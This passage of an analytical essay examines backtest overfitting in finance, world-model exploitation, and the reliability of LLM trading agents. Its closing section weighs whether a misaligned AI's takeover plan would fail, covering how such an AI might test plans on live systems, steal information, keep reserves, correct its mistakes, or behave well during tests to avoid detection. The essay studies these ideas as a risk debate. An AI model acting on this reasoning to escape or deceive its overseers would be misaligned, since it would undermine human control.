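The newest and largest comparison, Liu's *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026), had similar results. It covered 1,726 strategies from ten institutions between 2009 and 2025. Scaled to a volatility of 10%, the 1,694 with a full year of live data returned an average of 4.1% in the 12 months before launch and 1.0% in the 12 months after. Liu works for the asset manager that supplied the data, and the paper is still a preprint. It may understate the problem because it leaves out strategies that the institutions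 tested but never launched.

Measures of risk held up much better than returns. Volatility was higher in the year after launch than in the year before for 49% of the strategies, and the average loss on the worst 5% of days grew for 51%, which is what you would expect by chance. The largest fall from a peak was worse for 54%. These figures give little support to Liu's conclusion that risk deteriorates after launch. Since they are averages over launches in many different years, they also can't show how the risk forecasts would do in a crisis.

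*All that glitters is not gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared backtests of 888 trading algorithms from the online platform Quantopian with their results on later data. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance. The gap between backtested and later performance was wider for algorithms whose developers had run more backtests, as overfitting would predict. The later results were also simulated, so the algorithms' own trades can't have caused the gap.

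Suhonen and Lennkh later found that 349 strategies from 17 banks together had a live Sharpe ratio of 0.88 between 2008 and 2017, as LeCompte reports in *Alternative Beta Live*. This is compatible with the earlier figure of 0.31 for a typical strategy, because a pool has a higher Sharpe ratio than its typical member when the members' ups and downs partly cancel. If each strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 0.31 and the average correlation between them was 0.12, an equal mix of 349 would have a ratio of about 0.89. The strategies that traded shares did much worse as a group, with a ratio of 0.21.

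An investor who earns a quarter of what a backtest promised is disappointed but not ruined. Borrowing can change that. With leverage L, expected return μ above the interest rate, and volatility σ, a fund's capital typically grows faster than cash by about

Lμ − L²σ²/2

a year, if the fund keeps its leverage constant. Suppose it believes in a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 for a strategy with 10% volatility, so μ is 12%. Growth is then fastest at a leverage of 12 to 1. If the true Sharpe ratio is 0.31, μ is 3.1%, and at that leverage the fund will typically lose about 30% of its capital a year on a strategy that makes money. At 3 to 1 it would grow by about 5% a year more than cash.

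### Luck, costs, changed conditions and imitation

Trading costs can't explain the fall in Liu's sample, because the returns leave them out both before and after launch. Investors presumably did worse than those returns show. A strategy that replaces its whole portfolio every month, and pays 0.1% each time it buys and each time it sells, spends 2.4% a year on trading. At 10% volatility, that lowers its Sharpe ratio by 0.24.

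Liu found stronger evidence for changed conditions. The study sorted the strategies into fifths by how far similar ones had beaten or trailed their long-run average in the year before launch. Strategies launched after the weakest years improved by about 0.8 percentage points, while those in the two fifths launched after the strongest years fell by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points. This is again partly selection, because a bank that launches a strategy after its whole category has done well is choosing a lucky period, even if it tested only one set of rules.

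(Liu goes on to recommend cutting the forecast return by five points for each standard deviation by which the category has beaten its average. That seems too harsh. The strongest and weakest fifths of a normal distribution are about 2.8 standard deviations apart, so a difference of about five points between them supports a cut of only about two.)

Published research makes it possible to separate luck from imitation. McLean and Pontiff, in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, collected 97 characteristics that had predicted which shares would do best, from 80 academic studies. For most of them, they simulated buying the fifth of shares with the best predicted returns and short-selling the fifth with the worst. They then compared the original study's period with the gap before publication, which averaged 56 months, and with the years after publication, up to 2013:

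| Period | Average monthly return | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 0.58% | |
| After the study's data ended, before publication | 0.43% | 26% |
| After publication | 0.25% | 58% |

A lucky result should disappear as soon as new data arrive, whereas imitation should increase once the study is published. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat the 26% decline as the most that luck could explain, and the further 32 percentage points as the least that trading by readers could explain. Some of the 26% may also come from imitation, because traders can see drafts before publication. Returns in the first year of new data were about as high as before, which wouldn't be expected if the original results were pure luck, though one year is a small part of the sample.

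Share trading also became cheaper over these decades, which might have lowered the returns on all such strategies. To allow for this, McLean and Pontiff compared each predictor with the others in the same month, and still found a fall of 53% after publication. Trading in the relevant shares increased after publication, and short-selling rose in shares with low predicted returns relative to those with high predicted returns. Returns after publication were also lower for shares that were easy to trade. These findings are more consistent with investors copying the published strategies than with the original returns having been luck.

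After a predictor was published, its returns became more correlated with those of other published predictors and less correlated with those of predictors not yet published. Traders using several published predictors at once would produce this pattern. This shift is direct evidence, from a large sample, that correlations can change because people act on a model.

Falck and colleagues (2022), in *Why and how systematic strategies decay*, give more weight to overfitting. They asked why some published strategies lose more of their Sharpe ratio than others. The year of publication explained 30% of the differences. This fits both overfitting and exploitation by traders, since later researchers could search more data and later readers could trade more cheaply. Signs of overfitting, such as the number of operations needed to calculate the signal, explained another 15%. Measures of how easily traders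 could exploit a strategy added very little.

This contradicts McLean and Pontiff less than it seems to, because if imitation cut every strategy's return by a third, it would explain much of the average fall but none of the differences between strategies. Liu also found that strategies launched alongside many similar ones did no worse on average, but the number of launches is a poor measure of the money invested.

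### Held-out data and corrections for the number of trials

The simplest remedy for overfitting is to choose a strategy on one part of the data and test it on another. If the best of 100 worthless strategies showed a Sharpe ratio of 1.1 over five years, its expected Sharpe ratio on two further years is zero. But two years is a short test, and a worthless strategy still has a 24% chance of scoring above 0.5. If the researcher keeps testing new strategies on the same two years until one passes, the test no longer guards against overfitting. After ten worthless strategies, the chance that at least one scores above 0.5 is about 94%.

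Another remedy is to demand more from a backtest when more strategies have been tried. *Backtesting* (Harvey and Yan Liu, 2015) shows how much to cut a reported Sharpe ratio to allow for the other tests. The deflated Sharpe ratio makes a similar correction and also allows for returns that don't follow a normal distribution. CXO Advisory describes how Bailey, Borwein, López de Prado and Zhu calculate the shortest backtest an investor should accept for a given number of trials. For example, if all the strategies are worthless and independent, keeping the best one's expected Sharpe ratio in the backtest down to 1 requires about 2.4 years of data for 10 strategies, 6.3 years for 100 and 10.5 years for 1,000.

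These corrections need an honest count of the trials, including those that other researchers ran on the same prices. A Bayesian correction avoids the count but needs to know how good strategies usually are. Suppose that their true Sharpe ratios vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.3. With five years of data, the expected true value is then the reported one multiplied by

0.3²/(0.3² + 1/5) = 0.31

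so a reported 1.1 becomes 0.34. Smith and Winkler used a version of this method that estimates the spread of true values from the whole group of options. So did a similar paper published a year later, which one of its authors recalls in the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026). In finance, the whole group includes the strategies that the seller tried and discarded, which an outside investor rarely sees.

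All these methods estimate how a strategy would have performed in the market that produced the data. Suppose a fund finds a strategy that earns 5% a year, minus one percentage point for every $100 million that traders invest in it. Backtesting adds no money to the market, so a backtest correctly shows 5%, as does a test on held-out years. If the fund considered only this strategy and has a century of data, correcting for luck barely changes the estimate. The fund then invests $200 million and earns 3%. When two rivals notice the same pattern in the same data and invest $200 million each, all three funds lose 1% a year.

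A live trial with $10 million would earn 4.9%, close to the backtest's return. The fund could then increase the amount in steps to measure its own effect on the return before committing the full $200 million. It couldn't measure the effect of rivals who hadn't arrived yet, just as LTCM couldn't have learned from its profitable early years how other firms' sales would later hurt it.

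## Experiments with AI agents that plan or trade inside a model

A fund that backtests 1,000 strategies and trades the best one is using a crude version of a standard method in AI. In model-based reinforcement learning, one part of a system, called the world model, learns to predict what will happen after each possible action. Another part, the policy, learns to choose actions by trial and error within those predictions. Practice inside the world model is inexpensive and does no real damage, but it is internal validation because the policy encounters only situations that the world model produces.

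### How a planner exploits its model

Suppose a delivery robot's world model is right about 999 of the 1,000 doors in a building, but predicts that one locked door is open. The model is 99.9% accurate, but the planner searches for the shortest route, so if the locked door is on an apparent shortcut, the planner will choose that route every time. This is the same optimizer's curse that affects the choice of trading strategies.

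*RENEW* (2026) uses the term "model exploitation" for cases where a policy earns high returns from transitions that the world model gets wrong, and those returns disappear in the real environment. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), even a model with low prediction error can rank policies in the wrong order.

There is a mathematical limit to the damage, but it is a loose one. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the planner multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ, so that it looks about 1/(1−γ) steps ahead. If the model knows the rewards exactly, and its probabilities for the next step are never off by more than ε in total, then its estimate of any plan's value is off by at most

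γε/(1−γ)

as a share of the highest possible value. With ε at 1%, the error is at most 9% for a planner that looks 10 steps ahead. For one that looks 100 steps ahead, the limit is 99%, which guarantees almost nothing. (*On Training in Imagination* (2026) traces bounds of this kind to a 2002 result by Kearns and Singh.)

The limit also requires ε to hold for every action in every situation. A test on past data measures only the average error in the situations the data cover, and a planner optimizing for high scores can end up in situations they don't cover.

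In an early experiment, described in *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent entirely inside a learned imitation of a video game in which monsters shoot fireballs at the player. They found that the agent could exploit the imitation's flaws. To counter this, they raised the "temperature", a setting that makes the imitation more random, so that tricks that relied on one exact flaw worked less reliably. In *World Models* (2018), a longer account of the same research, they report that agents that did well at higher temperatures generally did better in the real game. The agent could play the real game without further training, so plans tested only in a model don't always fail.

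Researchers have since added other safeguards. *Physical AI* (2026) recommends short simulations that start from real situations, caution about uncertain predictions, fresh real data, and physical tests that don't depend on the model. A system can identify uncertain predictions by training several models and checking where they disagree, a method that the survey *World Models* (2026) also describes. For example, five models might predict scores of 10, 10, 11, 9 and 10 for one plan, and 30, 4, 25, 2 and 9 for another. The second plan has the higher average, 14 against 10. But if the planner subtracts each plan's standard deviation from its average, the first plan scores higher, 9.3 against 1.3.

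This works only if the models disagree where they are wrong. If no robot in the training data tried the locked door, all five models may predict that it is open. Similarly, S&P and Fitch could agree on a rating because both had data from years of rising house prices.

*Dream-MPC* (2026) compared predicted with actual returns over 30 test episodes of a simulated task in which the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. The differences were "quite small", probably because the system planned only a short way ahead and replanned at every step. Unlike a market, though, the pendulum follows the same dynamics however many agents act on it. Nobody can give a general figure for how much short planning horizons and frequent replanning help, because that depends on how far the planner moves away from its data.

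These experiments can all reproduce the selection problem in finance, but none includes rivals who copy the plan or lenders who react to it.

### Backtests that contain the answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can also be used to trade. A program gives the model prices and news, prompts it to choose what to buy or sell, and sends the orders to a broker or a simulator. Backtests of these agents have a weakness that backtests of older trading rules don't, because the model may have been trained on text written after the simulated date. An agent choosing trades for March 2022 may have been trained on reports of what happened in April.

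Leaving later prices out of the prompt doesn't remove the knowledge of them already in a language model. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) cites research in which language models recalled S&P 500 prices verbatim. The knowledge cutoff is also uncertain, since a model's knowledge can end months before the date its developer reports, according to *FINCOSMOS* (2026).

In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published trading agents on GPT-4o and compared their returns in the middle two quarters of 2021 with those in the last two of 2024. GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so it could have memorized market outcomes from the first period but not the second. The market rose by about 13–14% in both periods, but the agents' total returns were 50–72% lower in the second.

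*Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) uses a better measure, the agent's return minus the return from buying and holding. If an agent earned 30% in the first period and 15% in the second, its total return fell by half, but its advantage over buying and holding fell from about 16 points to less than 2.

A fall this large doesn't prove that memory was the cause, because the banks' fixed-rule strategies in the previous section lost about three-quarters of their performance after launch without using a language model. The direct tests of memory in *Profit Mirage* are more convincing. GPT-4o and two other models answered 2,000 questions about market events in 2022 and early 2023, with average scores between 85% and 93% depending on the type of question. The researchers also trained two small models on share data that included the test period. Accuracy on that period rose from 52% to 72% for one and from 55%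 to 77% for the other, while accuracy on new data fell by about a fifth.

The researchers also altered the news, prices or indicators that the agents received, and 69–82% of the predictions stayed the same. They interpret this as another sign of memory, but an agent could keep its prediction because it ignores most of its inputs or because the altered item didn't matter much.

Backtests can also let a strategy trade on news before it was published. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, tested a simple rule that buys a share for a day after good company news and short-sells it after bad news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by date, so they pair a headline from 4:05 p.m. with the 4:00 p.m. closing price. On 2026 data, the rule earned 0.32% per trade when the backtest traded at that close, but lost 0.07% when it had to wait until the next market opening after the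 headline.

### Longer tests

Many of the published successes came from tests of a few months on a handful of famous shares. FinMem, one of the agents in *Profit Mirage*, was originally tested on five shares over six months. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tried to repeat its results. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% return on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. The repeat produced 20% with one version of GPT-4o and 5% with another. Both versions did better than buying and holding Tesla, which fell by 20%, but worse than buying and holding Microsoft.

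The team then built FINSABER, a backtest that covers 2004 to 2024 and includes companies that later left the stock market. When it chose shares at random from the S&P 500 of the time, the results were:

| Strategy | Average annual return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| FinMem | -0.1% | -0.25 |

FinAgent, the other agent tested, earned 14.0% a year when FINSABER selected shares that had recently risen. Buying and holding earned 9.9%, but with a much higher Sharpe ratio. Both agents invested cautiously in rising markets, and both had a worse Sharpe ratio than buying and holding in falling markets.

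FINSABER reproduces two of the failures from finance: changed conditions and the selection of favourable tests. It doesn't remove the models' memory of financial history, and that memory should have helped the agents. They still did worse than buying and holding, which suggests that a model can memorize financial history without using it in its trades, or that the models memorized much less about ordinary companies than about Tesla.

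Wang's benchmark takes more precautions. It releases each headline only after its minute of publication, charges trading costs, and can disguise companies and dates. It covers a rising market in 2026, a falling one in 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. The average returns in the disguised runs were:

| | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 7.8% | -3.7% | 0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.3% | -8.4% | 13.7% |
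| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.1% | 0.4% | 25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2.4% | 1.4% | 7.4% |
| S&P 500 fund | 12.1% | -18.6% | 17.2% |
| Trend-following rule | 19.0% | -5.9% | 67.4% |

(The two Claude models had only one disguised run in each period. Two runs of the same model that differed only in a random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so small differences between models mean little.)

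The agents lost less than the market in 2022 mainly because they held more than half their money in cash. In 2020 they had 69% in shares at the market's peak, 14% at its low, and only 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. All the models' training data covered these events, so the disguise may have worked, or their memory of the events may not have helped much.

Wang then separated the return due to the market and common investment styles from the remainder, which investors call alpha and treat as a sign of skill. None of the 91 runs had a statistically significant alpha. That is weak evidence about any single run, because alpha would have to be about 14% a year to be detectable in one year of data. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was -2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from -4.7% to 0.1%. In tests with two of the models, agents did about as well without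 any headlines, and headlines about the wrong company made no clear difference either.

The agents followed instructions well. A rule that told a GPT-5.6 Luna agent to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or threatening markets reduced its share holdings in all six comparisons and cut its largest fall from a peak by 9.4 percentage points. The agents tested ran on small and mid-size models, so the results can't show what the largest ones would do. The benchmark charges an agent for moving the price with its own order, but other traders never respond to that order.

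### Live trading

An agent that trades on live prices can't have memorized the outcome in training. *LiveTradeBench* (Yu, Li and You, 2025) gave 21 language models simulated money for 50 trading days, from 18 August to 24 October 2025. The models traded 15 large American stocks and, separately, contracts on Polymarket, a site where people bet on events such as a recession.

| Model | Return on shares | Return on Polymarket |
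|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.3% | -33.7% |
| GPT-5 | 5.3% | -24.0% |
| Grok-4 | 4.3% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 3.6% | 20.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.0% | -35.2% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 1.8% | -57.6% |

All 21 models made money on shares, and four also made money on Polymarket. Claude Sonnet 3.7's gain of 20.5% is the best live result in the study, but a model's success in one market had almost no relationship with its success in the other.

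The agents' returns on shares may be due mostly to luck and a rising market. A portfolio with an annual volatility of 10%, typical of these agents, has a standard deviation of about 4.5% over 50 days. If no model had any skill and the 21 portfolios had a pairwise correlation of 0.9, the best and worst returns would differ by about 5 percentage points by chance, and the actual gap was 4.5. Yu and colleagues also don't list a market index alongside the returns.

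They did find one sign that the agents' decisions used current information. When they recalculated the Polymarket results as if each decision had taken effect several days late, returns were about 2 points lower. On shares, a two-day delay made almost no difference.

Newer models have since overtaken the ones in this test, which included GPT-5, but it isn't clear that they trade better. The correlation between a model's general ability, as rated by people in blind comparisons of chatbots, and its return on shares was only 0.05. Another live contest with pretend money began in November 2025, and *Evaluating Investment Logic in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes from it that being able to explain finance doesn't guarantee profitable trading. Such contests are hard to check because nobody can repeat the same market days with a different model, a problem that *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) calls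 a "reproducibility crisis".

In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) report on a larger group of agents that their company ran between June and August 2026. Users set up the agents to trade leveraged cryptocurrency contracts, mostly in practice accounts that started with $10,000. In the week ending 15 August, 15% of active agents made money, compared with 53% of a sample of small human traders on the same exchange.

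The agents ignored volatility when they decided how much to borrow. Their median leverage was 5 to 1 in both the calmest sixth of trades and the most volatile sixth, where prices were 5.7 times as volatile. The share of positions that ended in liquidation rose from 0.7% in the calmest sixth to 4.3% in the most volatile. In a liquidation, the exchange closes a position because losses have used up the trader's margin.

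The company also asked agents to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. Agents that stated the figure chose positions of the same size as agents that didn't, but 5.8% of their positions ended in liquidation, compared with 1.2% of the others. Perhaps agents were more likely to state the figure when they were about to take a large risk, but the calculation evidently didn't restrain them. An automatic order that closed each position after a 2% loss or a 4% gain would have improved the average result by 0.39% of the position, but the agents would still not have been profitable.

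Stronger models may not fix this. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 of these situations with three leading models from mid-2026 and found no measurable difference in decision quality.

Live tests with simulated orders expose agents to market conditions that their developers couldn't select in advance. But simulated orders don't move real prices, so these tests can't show what happens when many agents try to sell at once.

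### Several AI traders in one market

Economists have long studied herding, in which traders copy each other and ignore their own information. In a simple version, an asset is worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability, and each trader gets a private hint that is right 70% of the time. Two traders get good hints and buy. A third gets a bad hint, which cancels one of the good ones, so the asset still has a 70% chance of being worth $100. If the price is fixed at $50, the third trader should buy too, and so should everyone after. If the price has risen to $84 to reflect the first two purchases, the third trader should sell.

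In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025), both then at the Federal Reserve, repeated classic herding experiments with language models in place of people. The models relied more on their private information than people do and made more rational decisions, which suggests that AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles. They could still herd when herding was profitable and they were instructed to maximize profit, and they showed some human biases.

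This experiment is the best evidence that AI traders might make markets calmer, but it tests only one reason traders act alike. Each trader in it gets a private hint. In a real market, thousands of agents may use the same model to read the same headline, and they can place the same order even if they ignore each other completely. The experiment also doesn't test forced selling by traders who have borrowed, which caused much of the damage at LTCM and the British pension funds.

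Shared errors don't average out. The formula used for the volatility of 20 equal positions at LTCM also applies to traders' errors. If 100 traders make errors of equal size, the error of their average is 10% of one trader's error when the errors are independent and 55% when their correlation is 0.3. With 10,000 traders, it falls to 1% when the errors are independent but is still 55% when their correlation is 0.3.

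*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar problem in simulated markets. When the traders received deliberately misleading information, markets with language-model traders had a tracking error (roughly, how far prices strayed from fair value) five to seven times that of markets with only random traders. This happened because the models made the same mistakes. The formula predicts that the problem persists as the number of traders grows, but the simulations didn't test this. Real markets might dampen the effect if other traders profit from correcting the price.

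*Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) adds the feedback that economists call endogenous risk. Its simulated financial advisers all use the same risk models, their combined orders move prices, and the new prices feed back into each adviser's risk check. The simulation can estimate how bad a spiral would be under given assumptions, but it can't test whether real AI advisers would start one, because the feedback loop is built in.

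An earlier project by Barton and colleagues' company came closest to a real test. For 21 days in February and March 2026, 3,505 agents traded their users' real money in a market of 12 memecoins, which are joke cryptocurrencies with no earnings or assets behind them. Every agent used the same language model, Qwen3-235B, but users chose their own settings and instructions.

The coins traded in automated pools, where a formula raises the price with every purchase. If a pool of the simplest kind holds 100 units of the currency ether, a purchase of 0.01 ether raises the price by 0.02%. If 1,544 agents each buy that much, the price rises by a third, but a backtest of any one agent would show that its orders have almost no effect.

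On 1 March, 1,544 agents bought the same coin within an hour. Over the three weeks, Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 bursts of selling in which at least ten agents sold within ten minutes. The agents' holdings also became more alike as the project went on. The median account ended with about half its starting value, and only 16% made a profit.

The agents did crowd into the same trades, but the project doesn't show how much of their losses came from crowding. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees, so an agent that put all its money through 15 purchases and 15 sales would have lost half of it even at constant prices. The rules also eliminated the weakest coin from time to time, which gave everyone a reason to sell it. Users together withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, but the typical account did much worse than that. The project had no comparable market of human traders, or of agents with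 different models, so it can't show whether they would have rushed into the same coin.

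## What the financial cases imply for an AI's plans

Researchers who worry about AI often have in mind a misaligned system, meaning one that pursues goals its developers didn't intend. In the most dangerous scenarios, it attempts something large that nobody has done before, such as taking control of a country's institutions. The financial cases suggest a reason to expect such a plan to fail:

1. The AI can rehearse a large, unprecedented action only inside its own model of the world.
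2. That model will leave out some of the ways in which people and institutions react.
3. Omissions of this kind have defeated expert, well-funded modellers.
4. The AI's plan would therefore probably fail.
5. People would see it fail, early enough to respond.

The first three claims are the premises for the fourth. The fifth needs its own evidence, because a plan can go wrong for a long time before anyone notices.

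### Who has argued this

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend several parts of this argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), which predicts that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did. They note that a program can learn chess by playing against itself for a few hours, whereas self-driving cars took more than two decades because mistakes on real roads are dangerous. New knowledge about how society works will probably require experiments on people and organizations, and they doubt that societies will let those experiments grow quickly. They also expect a system that misinterprets its instructions to fail at less important tasks before anyone trusts it with a dangerous one.

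In *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, Barak and Edelman defend something close to the second premise. They argue that better analysis soon stops helping because large groups of people are so unpredictable, and that an AI's intelligence would therefore help it much less in long-term strategy than in engineering. If the error in a forecast doubles every month, a planner whose starting information is 1,000 times as accurate can forecast only about ten months further ahead, because ten doublings multiply an error by about 1,000.

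*Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) describes a possible world in which any scheme much more complicated than today's fails because of uncertainty. Grace doesn't claim that we live in that world, and she guesses that AI has a lot of room to surpass people.

None of these authors builds the argument on LTCM, value-at-risk or mortgage CDOs. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market fall in which automated trading may have played a part, but as an example of regulators responding to a new danger. Perhaps no one has defended the full argument in print using the financial cases as evidence.

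Its best-known opponents are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that people would lose to a superhuman AI just as they lose to the chess program Stockfish. Anyone can predict that Stockfish will beat a person, even though predicting its moves would require playing as well as it does. According to a review on Lawfare, the book leaves three questions open, one of which is whether a misaligned AI would succeed.

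The comparison with chess doesn't rebut the first premise, because a chess program knows the rules exactly, and a move has the same effect in its search as in the game. The program can also return to an earlier position and try another move, which Barak and Edelman note is impossible in the real world. But chess does suggest a good answer to the second premise, since Stockfish doesn't need to predict its opponent's next move if it can find a move of its own that works against every reply.

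Grace also points out that a planner in a competition needs only to do better than its opponents. A misaligned AI with a poor model of society might still win if everyone else's model were worse. Barak and Edelman expect its opponents to have AI tools of their own, which would narrow the gap. They also doubt that intelligence is what makes a good strategist. In Swedish army tests, men who became chief executives of large companies scored 0.85 standard deviations above average and doctors scored about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much. This is weak evidence about AI, since the scores cover only the human range and companies may choose leaders for their contacts or confidence.

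Jenner and Treutlein (2022) argue in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments* that Grace's objections either have answers in existing work or disappear when the case for AI risk is stated slightly differently.

### Rehearsal inside a model

Narayanan and Kapoor give a medical example of a misleading internal test. The software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the test data partly contained the answer. The same problem arises when a language model backtests trades on news it remembers. People's reactions to the tool didn't cause its failure, though, so the example has little bearing on the second premise.

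A misaligned AI might also test parts of its plan on live systems, such as websites or company networks, if it could act on them.

A misaligned AI could also learn from its ordinary work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organizations to give AI systems more important tasks as they prove reliable. This would give it years of experience with how managers, customers and officials behave. But it would learn much less about how they respond to discovering an AI working against them, and it couldn't easily find out without revealing itself.

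Small trials can also mislead. People's reactions to an AI may have a threshold, like the VaR limits at which banks start to sell. A company might ignore ten small irregularities in its accounts and shut down the whole system after the eleventh. An AI that had tested its plan in ten small steps would have seen every trial succeed, but its prediction for the full plan would be wrong.

The first premise is therefore too strong. A more plausible version is that an AI could test many parts of its plan in the real world but would have to guess how people would react to the whole plan.

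### What the model would leave out

LTCM is good evidence that knowing in general that models can be wrong isn't enough. The partners distrusted their model and raised its numbers, but their safety factors were too small. Under a normal distribution, a loss like that of August 1998 is a one-in-100 month if annual volatility is about 65%, which is 4.5 times the 14.5% the model predicted. To allow for that much volatility, the partners would have had to hold positions less than a quarter as large and give up more than three-quarters of their profits. In 1997 they had no way of knowing how large a safety factor they needed.

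An AI would have the same difficulty, even if it had read every account of LTCM's collapse. LTCM's partners also knew about earlier crises, but someone can know that models leave things out without knowing what a particular model is missing.

But an AI's model of the world could be much richer than LTCM's, which was mainly a table of volatilities and correlations. Language models learn from many descriptions of how people behave, and a planner could use a language model to simulate how a regulator or a rival would react. People can also build reactions into a model deliberately, as the Bank of England did in its system-wide exercise.

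Writers disagree about how accurate an AI's predictions of people could become. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because good forecasters already get almost everything they can from the available data. Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances very rapidly, replied that there is no reason to expect evolution to have brought people to the limit of forecasting ability. Narayanan and Kapoor answer in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they meant people with modern tools and training, whose abilities don't depend only on biology. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, another critical essay, describes their predictions about forecasting and persuasion as already false or soon to be.

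Even an AI that forecast elections better than anyone would find it harder to predict the response to its own plan to take over a country. It could learn from thousands of past elections, but no AI has attempted a takeover before. The rating agencies had a similar problem with mortgages, because their data covered many loans but only a few kinds of economic conditions.

The guide also gives a little evidence that social reactions are harder to predict than technology. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of *AI 2027*, published a forecast of AI development up to 2026. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, his technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but his predictions about social effects were wrong overall, even about the direction of change. He is only one forecaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with him about a lot, but they report that he conceded the point.

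They also argue that many limits on an AI's power lie outside the system, so it couldn't overcome them by improving its own design. This seems right for missing information. A faster computer wouldn't have helped LTCM find out what other funds owned. The AI would have to get the information from outside, perhaps by asking for it or stealing it.

### From omissions to a failed plan

The financial cases don't all support the third premise equally well. The rating agencies had fees to earn, so their failure is weak evidence about modellers who badly want the right answer. The failures of LTCM and Britain's pension schemes are better evidence, because LTCM's partners had invested their own money and the pension schemes were trying to reduce a risk.

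Even these cases, which people study because they failed, can't show how often such plans fail. Without that figure, the word "probably" in the fourth claim has little support. Suppose an AI considers 1,000 plans, of which ten would work. Its model approves nine of those ten, along with some of the 990 that would fail:

| Share of bad plans approved | Number of bad plans approved | Chance that an approved plan works |
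|---|---|---|
| 5% | About 50 | 15% |
| 1% | About 10 | 48% |
| 0.1% | About 1 | 90% |

An AI needs to find only one brilliant strategy, as one reader of Barak and Edelman's post objected, but it also has to recognize which one will work. Suppose 1% of its candidate plans would work, and all of those pass its model's tests. If 5% of the bad plans also pass, about five out of six of the plans it accepts will fail. If only 0.1% of the bad plans pass, about nine out of ten will succeed. The financial record doesn't show what share of bad plans pass such tests, even for hedge funds.

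**Reserves.** LTCM might have survived its bad model if it had borrowed less. With about $26 billion of capital behind the same portfolio, a leverage of 5 to 1, its loss of about $4.4 billion would have been 17% of its capital, and it could probably have waited for prices to recover. The firms that took over the portfolio had enough money to wait, and they made a profit, though there is little sign that they predicted the crisis any better.

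An AI could also keep reserves, or choose a plan that works under many reactions. But an AI that depends on other people's computers, accounts and permissions is in a position similar to that of a leveraged fund. Grace points out that AI systems may lack money, allies, legal rights and people's trust, and that people can decide how much access to give them. If people became suspicious, they could withdraw that access when the AI needed it most, much as LTCM's counterparties demanded more collateral when they expected it to fail. A deadline would have a similar effect, because an AI that expected its developer to replace it next month couldn't wait a year for better conditions.

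**Correcting mistakes.** An AI that acts in small steps can also change its plan when a prediction turns out wrong. Suppose each step depends on a prediction about how people will react, and the AI is right 90% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, its chance of completing the plan depends heavily on how many of them it can repair:

| Mistakes the AI can repair | Plan with 10 steps | Plan with 20 steps |
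|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 12% |
| Half | 60% | 36% |
| Nine in ten | 90% | 82% |

This objection is serious because ordinary plans usually allow for corrections. But a secret plan allows fewer, since the first mistake may lead people to switch the AI off. Some large actions also can't be divided into steps that are useful on their own.

Markets respond to exploitation unusually fast because thousands of traders are looking for the same opportunities and can profit by acting first. Most institutions respond more slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor describe air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous costs, and regulators who have been slow to act on social media. An AI might find slow institutions easier to predict, and it would have more time before they stopped it.

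Their account is hard to combine with the financial argument, because the slowness that delays the benefits of AI might also delay the defence against it. But slow institutions may also take years to give an AI access to anything important. They can surprise experts too, as the European Commission did when it blocked General Electric's purchase of Honeywell. And some reactions outside finance are fast, such as a company closing an account within minutes.

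### Whether people would see the plan fail

LTCM made money for about four years before it failed, so early success doesn't validate a model. If a flawed plan had a 2% chance of failing visibly each month, it would still have a 38% chance of getting through four years without a failure. If a sound plan were certain to get through, a clean four-year record would be only about 2.6 times as likely for the sound plan as for the flawed one.

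The financial cases weaken the claim that a dangerous AI would fail earlier, less important tests. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down. Early tests would probably catch a system that crude, but a system whose faults appeared only in conditions the tests didn't cover would pass.

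A misaligned AI might also deliberately behave well during tests. Narayanan and Kapoor consider deception an engineering problem that developers can work on, partly by examining what happens inside the system. LTCM's lenders had no comparable way to inspect the partners' thinking. Whether this advantage is enough to detect deception depends on how well developers can interpret what they find.

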